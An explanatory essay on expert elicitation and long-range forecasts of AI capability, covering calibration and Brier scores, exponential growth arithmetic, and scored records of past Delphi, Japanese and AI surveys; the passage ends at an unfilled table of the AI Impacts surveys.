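# Expert forecasts of AI capability growth over fifteen years

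## What expert elicitation is, and what fifteen years of exponential growth means

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting numerical judgements, with their uncertainty, from people who know a subject. Engineers and regulators have used it for decades on matters such as nuclear safety and volcanic hazard, where the record of past cases is too short to give an answer. More recently, researchers have used it to ask panels of computer scientists, economists and skilled forecasters what AI systems will be able to do ten or twenty years ahead, and how much harm those systems may do to whole societies. In mid-2025, for example, the organisers of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey, asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, and they asked again in spring 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

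Forecasting AI capabilities fifteen years ahead is hard partly because people are poor at quantifying their own uncertainty. Several of the quantities behind AI progress have also been growing exponentially, so small errors become very large over fifteen years.

### Why ask people for numbers

Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, treats expert judgement as an addition to other evidence, not a cheap replacement for research. In a talk on the same material, *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan says it is worth using when someone must decide before the needed science can be finished. AI policy fits that condition well enough, because no experiment run today will measure the AI systems of 2040, and governments will have made most of the relevant decisions by then.

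Morgan also warns that knowing a lot about a subject does not always help a person predict it, and that we should be more doubtful that predictive expertise exists as questions move from physical facts to the behaviour of people and societies. A chip designer's forecast of chip performance therefore deserves more trust than the same person's forecast of unemployment.

Expert forecasts need numbers because the same word can mean very different probabilities to different people. Morgan reports that members of a small, senior scientific committee at the US Environmental Protection Agency put probabilities on the words proposed for the agency's cancer guidelines. The lowest probability that members would still call "likely" varied by a factor of ten thousand between them. They would presumably have signed a sentence containing the word without noticing that they disagreed.

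### The steps of an elicitation

The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (2018) requires much the same sequence for every elicitation method: define the question, select the experts, decide what form the answers will take, review the evidence, elicit judgments in a way that counters known biases, and record the reasons. Forecasting panels add two final steps, resolution and scoring.

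**Choosing the panel.** Morgan wants a panel to include every major school of thought and does not care whether it is statistically representative. Organisers of large surveys do care about representativeness. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) drew up lists of people in four fields and then checked who had answered. They found that 28% of respondents, compared with 14% of those invited, had ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how best to direct resources towards improving the world. Giving these respondents less weight to correct the imbalance hardly changed the overall results. This suggests that this particular bias had little effect, but weighting can only correct for recorded traits.

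Reputation is a weak guide to who will forecast well. The University of Cambridge's *Experts Only* describes William Sutherland and Mark Burgman's case for testing experts, which cites evidence that highly regarded experts routinely do no better than novices at making judgements. Superforecasters have passed such a test by making some of the most accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. Murphy and colleagues define a superforecaster as someone who either finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament funded by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, or did very well on the public site Good Judgment Open. The tournament's best performers continued to forecast well over several years, so luck does not explain their results. But superforecasters earned the title by forecasting geopolitical events over periods short enough to score.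 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, cautions that the skill may not carry over to distant and unprecedented events.

A usable question comes with a rule, fixed in advance, for settling it. Even careful organisers can get the wording wrong. Murphy and colleagues had to discard a question about AI in school classrooms because respondents had read it in opposite ways. People may also forecast different stages of the same process. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when ordinary products use it, and when it measurably changes the economy or society. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. Sarma and colleagues also report that framing the same definition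 differently can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years, which is most or all of the period a fifteen-year forecast covers.

Experts give a probability for an event that either happens or does not, and percentiles for a quantity. The 25th percentile is the value that the expert thinks the quantity has a 25% chance of falling below. People who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring, so Morgan asks for the extremes first and the best guess last. He gives the example of asking a colleague for the longest time a drive to the airport could take. The colleague first says 45 minutes, and recalls a 60-minute drive that made him miss his flight only when asked whether it has ever taken longer. After one more push, he raises the maximum to 65 minutes.

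A rationale is a respondent's written explanation of a forecast. It lets readers see whether two people who gave the same number agree or reached it from incompatible views of the world. Morgan often brings a junior colleague who has just reviewed the literature and can point out when an expert's answer seems to conflict with some group's results. Sometimes the expert had forgotten the work, but more often the expert knows it and distrusts the group's instruments, which is also worth recording.

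Some expert elicitations stop after one round of answers. A Delphi study runs for several, and between rounds the respondents see the group's anonymous answers and may change their own. Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and others developed the method at RAND in the 1950s and 1960s. In *Experiments in Group Prediction*, Dalkey (1968) found that opinions usually converge markedly from round to round. But a group can converge on a wrong answer, particularly if its members have all read the same things.

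In a newer variant, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts make private estimates before and after an open discussion. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses it to estimate how much AI helps cyber attackers. For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the true value lies within that range. A single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work by people who understand both AI and the field in question.

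The simplest way to combine experts' answers is to take the median, the middle answer when all are put in order. Murphy and colleagues note that it performs well across many settings. They also build pooled distributions, which mix every expert's full range into one curve to show both how unsure individuals are and how far they disagree. Other practitioners give more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. Morgan generally prefers not to combine answers. If half a panel thinks AI progress will stop soon and the other half thinks it will speed up, a middle figure may describe a future that nobody on the panel expects.

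Resolving a question means settling it by the rule fixed in advance. Murphy and colleagues prefer to use outside data. Where none exist, they plan to ask the panel on the resolution date for its best estimate of the true value, which they call dynamic resolution. They also describe intersubjective metrics, which score a forecast by comparing it with other participants' forecasts, though no question in the first three waves of their survey relied on them. Both methods make vague but important questions scorable, but forecasters then have to predict what other people believe, which could differ from what is true.

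### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of a probability forecast. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose four of five events happen. A forecaster who said 80% each time scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 on each of the four and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 on the fifth, an average of 0.16. One who said 50% each time averages 0.25. One who said 100% each time scores 0 on the four and 1 on the fifth, an average of 0.20, which is worse than the forecaster who said 80%. Someone who believes the probability is p and reports q can expect a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 −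 p)q², which is smallest when q equals p. Forecasters therefore get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and statisticians call a score with this property proper.

Percentile forecasts need a different check. If a forecaster gives a 25th percentile of 20 and a 75th percentile of 60, the outcome should land between 20 and 60 about half the time over many such questions. If outcomes land inside much less often, the intervals are too narrow. A forecaster can still hit half by mixing absurdly wide intervals with absurdly narrow ones, so Murphy and colleagues also penalize the distance between each stated percentile and the outcome. An outcome 10 units below the stated 25th percentile adds a penalty of 7.5 points, while one 10 units above it adds 2.5, because the outcome should be above that percentile three times out of four.

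People tend to do badly on this check because they give ranges that are too narrow. Morgan summarises 21 studies, covering more than 10,000 questions, that measured how often the truth fell outside a range meant to miss it only 2% of the time. It fell outside far more often. Physicists have made the same mistake. For over two decades, the recommended values for the speed of light had error bars that excluded the best value measured since. *Health Opportunity Costs*, which elicited estimates from clinicians and policy specialists, asked for 80% intervals because overconfidence is typically milder there than at the extremes. It would be surprising if AI forecasters were immune, so a stated range for 2040 is probably best read as too narrow until someone shows otherwise.

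Nobody can yet show that expert forecasts of AI over fifteen years are accurate. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. If the true rate is 70%, it takes about eighty resolved questions to tell a forecaster who says 70% from one who says 60%. Questions about 2040 have no outcomes yet, and Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Organisers can ask the same people short-range questions and see who does well, but that helps only if accuracy over one year predicts accuracy over fifteen, and there is a specific reason to doubt this for anything that grows exponentially.

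### What fifteen years of doubling does

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by a constant factor in each equal period. The time it takes to double is its doubling time. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount, exponential growth is a straight line. On an ordinary scale, it looks flat for a long while and then very steep. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it. In the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, the last step adds 8, the total already reached. People tend to expect constant increases, so they underestimate how large an exponentially growing quantity will become, a tendency psychologists call exponential growth bias.

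Fifteen years is 180 months, so a quantity with a doubling time of d months doubles 180/d times and grows by a factor of 2^(180/d).

| Doubling time | Growth in 1 year | Doublings in 15 years | Growth in 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4-fold | 7.5 | about 180-fold |
| 12 months | 2-fold | 15 | about 33,000-fold |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 22.5 | about 5.9 million-fold |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | about 26 | about 55 million-fold |
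| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 50 | about 10^15-fold |

The top row is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. O'Neill and colleagues estimate that the difficulty of the tasks AI models can complete doubles every seven months. Doubling every 3.6 months is roughly twice as fast. They extend their trend by six years and get a factor of more than 1,000, but warn that it may not hold for real-world tasks. Extending the same trend by fifteen years, two and a half times as long, gives a factor tens of thousands of times larger.

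In the rows for seven and eight months, the forecasts differ by 16% after one year, a gap that a noisy measurement could easily hide, and ninefold after fifteen years. Two experts can therefore fit the same data well and both score well on next year's question, yet still be far apart on 2040. The effect is larger at faster rates. Changing a doubling time of about seven months by one month adds or removes about four doublings over the fifteen years, while the same change to a doubling time of about 3.6 months adds or removes ten or more.

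This is also why combining growth forecasts needs care. Morgan warns firmly against feeding a combined judgement into a non-linear model, and 2^(180/d) is highly non-linear. If one expert expects a doubling time of five months and another expects nine, their average is seven, which gives growth of 55 million-fold. Averaging the growth each expert's forecast implies instead gives about 34 billion-fold, some 600 times larger, because the faster expert's figure accounts for nearly all of the total. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, so readers of a panel's headline number need to know which one the organisers used.

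The bottom row raises another doubt. Suppose the quantity is the length of task an AI system can complete, starting at one hour. Growth of 33,000-fold gives a task of about 16 working years, which is at least imaginable as a large project. Growth of 55 million-fold gives more than 27,000 working years, and 10^15-fold gives hundreds of billions. Either growth slows or the measure stops being meaningful long before tasks reach that length.

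### Where the curve bends

Growth that looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off, follows an S-curve. Growth in anything with a ceiling must eventually level off. A test score cannot pass 100%, nor can the share of working hours in which people use AI. The usual formula is the logistic curve, y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where K is the ceiling, r sets the early growth rate, t is time, and m is the moment when y reaches half the ceiling.

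Forecasters have difficulty seeing the bend in a logistic curve until late. The percentage by which growth has fallen short of a pure exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling already reached. At 1% of the ceiling the shortfall is only 1%, and few measurements of AI are good enough to detect that. With an early doubling time of seven months, the curve then reaches half its ceiling in less than four years. So even when a long straight line on a logarithmic chart gives good evidence of the growth rate, it is poor evidence of how long the growth will last.

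The date of the slowdown matters as much as the growth rate. Three forecasters could all accept a seven-month doubling time but disagree about when growth will slow. If, for simplicity, any slowdown is treated as a complete stop, the forecaster who expects it after five years predicts 380-fold growth. Stopping after ten years gives about 145,000-fold growth, and continuing for all fifteen gives 55 million-fold. Past measurements can't distinguish between these forecasts, so the disagreement must come from the forecasters' views about electricity, money, chips, training data, or whether AI will speed up AI research. A useful rationale explains these views, and a panel that publishes only its numbers leaves them out.

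### Systemic risk

Panels forecast harm as well as capability, including systemic harm. Systemic risk generally means the risk of harm that spreads through connected systems, such as finance, infrastructure or government, and affects a whole society. In an example from O'Neill and colleagues, AI misinformation weakens institutions, which then do a worse job of overseeing AI safety. The EU AI Act uses the term more narrowly, for risks from the most capable general-purpose AI models. According to Murray and colleagues' summary, the Act's code of practice singles out four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

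The general sense is harder to elicit. Murray and colleagues split a risk into how often someone sets off a chain of events, how likely the chain is to run to its end, and how much damage follows, and they have experts estimate each piece. They do not claim that this works for diffuse harms that cascade over time, such as disruption of the labour market. A large part of the difficulty is that the pieces are connected. If a country's payment system, power grid and hospital network each have a 10% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail that year is 0.1%. If they share one cause that takes down all of them or none, the probability is 10%, so an expert who is exactly right about each system could still misjudge the chance of all three failing by a factor of a hundred.

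## Long-range expert forecasts that have already come due

Many of the dates experts have forecast for future technologies have now passed. RAND ran the first large panel in 1963 and 1964, and the Japanese government has asked scientists similar questions about every five years since 1971. Researchers have also compared expert forecasts of solar and wind costs with actual costs in 2019, and the earliest surveys about human-level AI are now old enough to check against events. Reported hit rates range from under half to about 70%, and much of the difference probably comes from how strictly the reviewers counted.

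### The RAND study of 1964

Gordon and Helmer (1964) describe the first published Delphi study in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. They approached about 150 people, and 82 returned at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 worked for or advised RAND, and the outsiders included the writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires, about two months apart, with an average of 14 or 15 replies per round.

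The science panel first named breakthroughs that the world needed and that seemed feasible within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer reduced the replies to 49 items and asked how likely each was to happen in each of several periods. They used the answers to calculate the year by which each respondent gave the item a 50% chance. In later rounds, dissenters also gave their reasons. When Gordon and Helmer repeated a question, the range holding the middle half of the answers typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original width.

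Even so, the panels disagreed more the further ahead they looked. If the median respondent expected an event in x years, the middle half of the answers ran, on average, from about 2x/3 to 5x/3 years. When the median was fifteen years, a quarter of the panel typically expected the event within ten years, and another quarter expected it after twenty-five years or never.

Gordon (2016) revisited the study in *The Delphi Method* and listed thirteen forecasts as on target and five as big misses. The table gives some of the items whose 1964 dates are clear. The verdicts are Gordon's, except the one on the IQ test.

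| Event | Median year | Middle half of answers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, simple contraception, such as a pill | 1970 | 1970–1983 | On target |
| New materials for very light construction | 1971 | 1970–1978 | On target |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | Miss |
| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Miss |
| Machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | Not by 2000 |
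| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Miss |

Gordon's count of thirteen successes out of eighteen comes from a review of his own study, which he calls cursory. He also gives credit for things that came late. He lists automatic translation as a success, though the panels expected translating machines to be helping world communication by 1984 and most people had nothing of the sort until decades later. His list is therefore better evidence of whether the experts picked things that would eventually happen than of whether they knew when.

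The space panel agreed closely about events due within about fifteen years, but was still wrong. Gordon and Helmer attributed the agreement to the firm timetable that space specialists expected to keep. The combined forecast for 1984 included a permanent base on the Moon and crewed flights past Mars and Venus. None of this happened, because the United States cut its space budget and the timetable lapsed. The panel had in effect assumed that funding would continue, and any AI forecast that assumes today's rate of investment runs the same risk.

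The experts predicted population less accurately than a simple trend would have. Gordon and Helmer remark that their panel's forecast was well below an extrapolation of past growth. The median forecast for 2000 was 5.1 billion people, which they give as 65% more than in 1963. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Growth of 2% a year from the same starting point, roughly the rate of the early 1960s, gives about 6.4 billion, an error a third as large. For 2100 the panel expected about 8 billion, and Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, points out that the world had 7.8 billion people by 2020. The panel expected growth to slow, mainly because of the spread of birth control, and it eventually did, but later than they forecast.

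The automation panel first considered a loosely worded item about machine intelligence, and at least a quarter of its answers were "never". Gordon and Helmer then rewrote the item to ask about a machine that could understand standard IQ tests, printed in English, and score above 150. The median forecast was 1995, then 1990 in the next round. Some of the change in answers may reflect turnover in the panel, but the rewording clearly mattered. Machines that can answer general printed questions of this kind arrived only with the large language models of the 2020s, so the panel's forecast was about thirty years too early.

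Almost everyone on the automation panel considered unemployment from automation a very serious problem. A third expected social upheaval, but the majority thought retraining and similar measures would prevent the worst. The war panel's median estimate of the chance of another major war within 25 years was 20%. No such war had occurred by 1989, but one outcome isn't enough to tell whether 20% was right.

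### Japan's surveys, and what counts as "realised"

Japan is unusual in having systematically checked its past forecasts. In its technology surveys, experts estimate over two Delphi rounds when each of hundreds of specific developments will come about within roughly the next thirty years. The first survey, published in 1971, had 644 topics, and the fifth, in 1992, had 1,149. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a government body, has run the surveys since the fifth. NISTEP's *The 5th Technology Forecast* includes the first check, which covered 530 of the 1971 topics and found that 64% had come about wholly or in part. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports a later check of all five surveys, with a figure of around 70%.

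Yokoo's figure is based on the judgements of twelve expert panels, which graded each topic "fully realized", "partially realized" or "not realized". "Partially realized" covered topics of which only some elements had come about, as well as topics that could be called realised from some points of view but not from others. The panels did not compare forecast years with actual years, because they would have struggled to date the realisation of many topics. A development expected in 1980 that arrived in 2005 therefore counted the same as one that arrived on time.

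Figures from the research institute IFENG show how much of the headline rate consists of partial successes. IFENG's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the position about twenty years after each survey:

| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 20% | 51% | 29% |
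| Fourth (1987) | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The same assessment could be used to claim that the experts of 1992 were right 10% of the time or 68% of the time. Neither figure is quite fair, because some topics had forecast dates more than twenty years off and were not yet due. The fall in full successes from 28% to 10% doesn't necessarily mean that experts got worse, since Yokoo notes that the later surveys included more basic science alongside technologies with an obvious use.

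Yokoo also found that the share of fully realised topics keeps rising over time, but about 30% stay unrealised however long one waits. This suggests that the experts were better at predicting what would happen than when. Topics they expected early did better than topics they expected late. Information and communication technology had a high share of fully realised topics, while transport and energy did poorly.

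Forecasts on individual topics were sometimes too late and sometimes too early. In the sixth survey, experts expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep, in February 1997, just after the experts had answered. Yokoo thinks this exposes a weakness of the method, since a median hides the few people who see a breakthrough coming. For stopping cancer from spreading through the body, each new survey pushed the date back. The fifth survey put practical treatments in 2007, and the ninth put the technique in 2023 and its general clinical use in 2032.

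Some forecasts failed because a better technology appeared. The fifth survey's panel expected an international ISDN network, a digital telephone system, to link almost every country by 2004, but the internet made it unnecessary. From the start, the surveys had described much of what people now do on the internet, including a worldwide real-time system for travel and hotel reservations, which the 1971 panel expected by 1980. The ISDN forecast was wrong, strictly speaking, but anyone who had relied on it to plan for cheap worldwide data links would have been well prepared.

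A correct forecast that a technology will exist can still misjudge its effect. Washida and Yahata (2020), in *Predictive value of horizon scanning for future scenarios*, explain that reviewers of Delphi forecasts generally count a technology as realised once a company or laboratory releases a product that uses it, however few people buy it. They contrast this with a separate Japanese government forecast from 1991, which put the market for personal mobile communications at about $2 billion in 2000 if a breakthrough came. The market reached about $10 billion in 1999. A forecast that mobile phones would exist would have counted as correct, but the estimate of market size, which mattered to Japanese manufacturers, was too low by a factor of about five.

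### Solar power and other energy technologies

Steady trends seem to explain why computing forecasts did so well in Japan, and they had the same effect elsewhere. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a list of 100 technical developments for the year 2000. About 45% came true, against an expected 90–95%, according to Coefficient Giving's evaluation of technology forecasts for that year. Albright (2002) sorted the same list by field and judged about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication correct, but fewer than about half in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to steady trends in computing hardware, which was already getting more capable and cheaper in 1967 and continued to do so.

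If that is right, perhaps forecasters should rely less on expert opinion and more on extending trends. Energy is the best test of this so far. It is also the closest parallel to AI, because the cost of solar panels has changed by a roughly constant percentage over long periods, as have several measures of AI.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way, Verdolini and Diaz Anadon, PNAS, 2021) tested two kinds of forecast against the costs observed in 2019. The first were ranges that experts had previously given for future costs. The second came from statistical models that used only the data available in various past years. The comparison was possible for six technologies, including solar panels, wind power and electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen.

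The models were of two kinds. In one, cost falls by a constant percentage each year, as in a generalised version of Moore's law. The other uses Wright's law, under which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law can be written as cost = A·x^(−b), where x is everything produced so far and A and b are constants that the modeller fits to past data. Each doubling of x multiplies cost by 2^(−b), so b = 0.32 means a fall of 20% per doubling. If cumulative production grows exponentially, x = x₀e^(gt), then cost = A·x₀^(−b)·e^(−bgt), which is a constant percentage fall per year. The two laws therefore give the same curve unless the growth rate of cumulative production changes. Both kinds of model produce a central forecast and a range, which is wider if costs have moved more erratically in the past.

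The models' ranges contained the 2019 costs much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer to the observed averages. Meng and colleagues also made forecasts for ten technologies in 2030 and found that the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. The experts, who were forecasting their own field, showed the overconfidence that Morgan describes.

For almost all the technologies, costs fell further than either the experts or the models had predicted. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because government policies and market forces pushed many technologies forward together, changing the whole energy sector. Models fitted to past data cannot predict such a change, and the experts didn't predict it either.

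Wright's law shows one way a well-informed expert could make this error. Suppose cost falls 20% with each doubling of production, and production doubles every two and a half years. After fifteen years, production has doubled six times and cost has fallen by 74%. An expert who knows the 20% figure exactly but expects production to double only every five years will predict three doublings and a 49% fall. The true cost is then about half the predicted cost, and the expert's only mistake was underestimating how much of the technology people would buy.

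The result is limited as evidence about AI. It covers only six technologies and one end year, and the same policies affected several of the technologies, so their errors aren't independent. Fitting such models also requires a long series of past costs, which exists mostly for technologies that survived. A fair test would include technologies whose trends broke early. Costs are also easier to compare over time than AI capabilities, because a dollar per watt meant much the same in 2019 as in 2005, while researchers replace AI tests as systems approach the maximum score.

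Experts have sometimes been too optimistic about energy, too. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament on existential risk expected some climate technologies to progress more than they did. Older forecasts also erred in both directions. The 1964 panels expected fusion and IQ-test machines too early but underestimated population, and the Japanese government's forecast for mobile phones was too low. These examples tentatively suggest that experts tend to predict breakthroughs too early and underestimate things that are already growing fast. AI forecasts involve both kinds of prediction, because computing power is growing steadily but turning it into human-level ability may or may not require new ideas.

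### The first surveys about human-level AI

The 1964 panel answered its question about IQ tests during the peak of AI hype, which Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving, dates from 1956 to 1973. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because the earlier optimism had proved mistaken. Surveys on the subject became common only much later.

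Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's. They published the results in *How long until human-level AI?* (2011). Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI would reach each of four milestones: passing a third-grade school test, passing the Turing test, doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and going beyond human level. In a Turing test, a judge holds typed conversations and tries to tell the machine from a person.

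The median dates for passing the Turing test were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. When asked to imagine an enormous increase in funding, respondents moved their dates by only a few years. They agreed that superhuman AI would not come before the other three milestones, but disagreed on the order of those three. The survey is weak evidence of what the field at large believed in 2009, because only 21 people answered and people who attend a conference on general AI are more likely than most computer scientists to think it achievable.

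In 2020, the first of those dates, the best-known language model was OpenAI's GPT-3. It could write fluent paragraphs, but a judge who knew what to ask could expose it fairly easily. Five years later, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges talk for five minutes with a person and a model at once. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had instructions to adopt a human persona, as the human 73% of the time. The median respondent had given AI a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020 and a 50% chance by 2040. If a five-minute test counts, AI passed fifteen years before the 50% date, which was earlier than respondents expected but well within the range they allowed. Someone who had in mind a long interrogation by experts could fairly consider the question unsettled.

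Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence: a survey of expert opinion*. They invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 replied. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They told respondents to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption. The later AI Impacts surveys of researchers use the same term for something much harder, machines that beat human workers at every task, so the two sets of dates are not comparable.

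| Group | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on general AI and its impacts | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
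| All respondents | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The dates in each column are group medians. Response rates ranged from 10% among the Greek researchers to 65% at the general AI conferences, which supplied the largest group and one of the earliest sets of dates. People who take the idea seriously are probably more likely to answer a questionnaire about it, so the overall medians may be skewed toward early dates. The most cited authors gave a 50% date ten years later than the overall median, though only 29 of them replied.

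All the 10% dates have passed, and the earliest 50% date is 2040. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and it could draft letters, explain textbook material and write short programs, but it often invented facts. By the end of 2024 the leading models could solve hard mathematics and programming problems, but no system could do most human jobs as well as a typical worker. The milestone had not arrived by any group's 10% date, which is what people who gave it a 10% chance should have expected. This outcome gives only weak support to the forecast. Someone who had said 10% by 2022 gave a 90% chance to what happened, and someone who had said 50% gave it a 50% chance, so the evidence favours the 10% forecast by less than two to one. It favours a confident sceptic who said 1% over both, again by less than two to one.

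Müller and Bostrom also asked what effect such machines would have on humanity in the long run. On average, respondents gave about a one-in-three chance that the effect would be bad or extremely bad, including an 18% chance of "extremely bad", which the questionnaire equated with an existential catastrophe. These forecasts have no date and depend on the machines being built first, so nobody can score them yet.

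### Why so few old forecasts can be scored

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for a good record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. He was working for Open Philanthropy, which makes such forecasts about its own grants. He searched for past studies, considered scoring old forecasts himself and commissioned new research, but concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from these efforts.

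Vague wording was the most basic obstacle to checking these forecasts. One forecaster said in 1972 that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which can be checked against the measured figure of about 370. The 1964 RAND study, by contrast, forecast a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that networks have grown so steadily since the late 1960s that this could have come true in different decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. The problem is worst for anything that grows exponentially, because a loose reading and a strict one can come true decades apart.

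He is just as critical of the study's claim that automation would advance to "high-IQ machines" by 2000, and asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count. It would have, because the questionnaire defined the machine by its ability to answer printed questions and score above 150. Gordon and Helmer left this definition out when they condensed their results into a readable picture of the year 2000. Some of the vagueness in old forecasts may therefore come from the summaries that later readers use, but not all of it does. Gordon and Helmer themselves admitted that many of their questions, perhaps most, were ambiguous, and that they had asked for exact dates for gradual developments. Ten years later, RAND itself published a critique of the Delphi method by Harold Sackman, who included vague questions among his criticisms.

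Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to check. One forecast from 1967 predicted how many people aged 14 and over would live in the United States in 2000. The researchers Muehlhauser commissioned found two sources with different figures, and one source counted only people aged 15 and over.

Most old forecasts also lack probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. And without a simple method for comparison, a hit rate isn't evidence of skill, because anyone can do well by predicting easy things. We can't tell whether Japan's 70% hit rate is impressive without knowing how a group of science students, or a reader of popular magazines, would have done on the same topics.

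Muehlhauser adds that organisers rarely planned to check their forecasts, so respondents had little reason to try hard. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known long-range studies had gone back to score the forecasts. Japan's reviews come closer to doing this than he suggests, but they would fail most of his other tests because they don't score probabilities or dates.

The study he commissioned has some of the same weaknesses. Mullins, in *Retrospective Analysis Longterm Forecasts*, analysed 423 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, on economics and population as well as technology. Forecasts based on trend analysis did better than those based on expert opinion, which agrees with the energy results, and forecasters who got the date wrong were early about as often as they were late. Mullins compared the methods with a model of random guessing that Muehlhauser doesn't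 find convincing, so it remains unclear how much better than chance any of them did. Errors don't always split evenly between early and late, either. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) describes a 1969 Delphi forecast that its contributors found over-optimistic when they reviewed it years later.

Older evidence also casts doubt on whether expertise makes forecasts more accurate. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the specific subject was unrelated to it. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which fits Morgan's warning about forecasts of people and societies.

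Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, avoided most of these problems by designing his questions for scoring from the start. His project on expert political judgement gave respondents answers that covered every possibility without overlapping, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same, so one can work out how a random guesser would do. Most of the results in his 2005 book concern forecasts of up to five years. Muehlhauser notes that accuracy had moved towards chance without reaching it, and by less than he had assumed, although people often cite the results as proof that experts do no better than chance beyond five years.

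*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski, Satopää and Chen, 2023) scored forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years, made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists beat generalists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the topics where specialists had no advantage even in the short run. This gives some support to using short-range questions to identify whose long-range forecasts deserve attention. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that rarely change, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Predicting that a border will stay where it is will be right in most decades, and no equally safe prediction exists for a quantity that doubles every few months.

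## The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

The first surveys about human-level AI were small. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has since put similar questions to thousands of people who publish AI research. It ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, and published the results of the last round in September 2026. The wording hardly changed between rounds, so the series is probably the best record of how researchers' expectations have moved.

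Two of its questions are about when machines will match all human work. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour is reached when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions are stricter than the one Müller and Bostrom used.

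| Round | Invited | Response rate | Answers analysed | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
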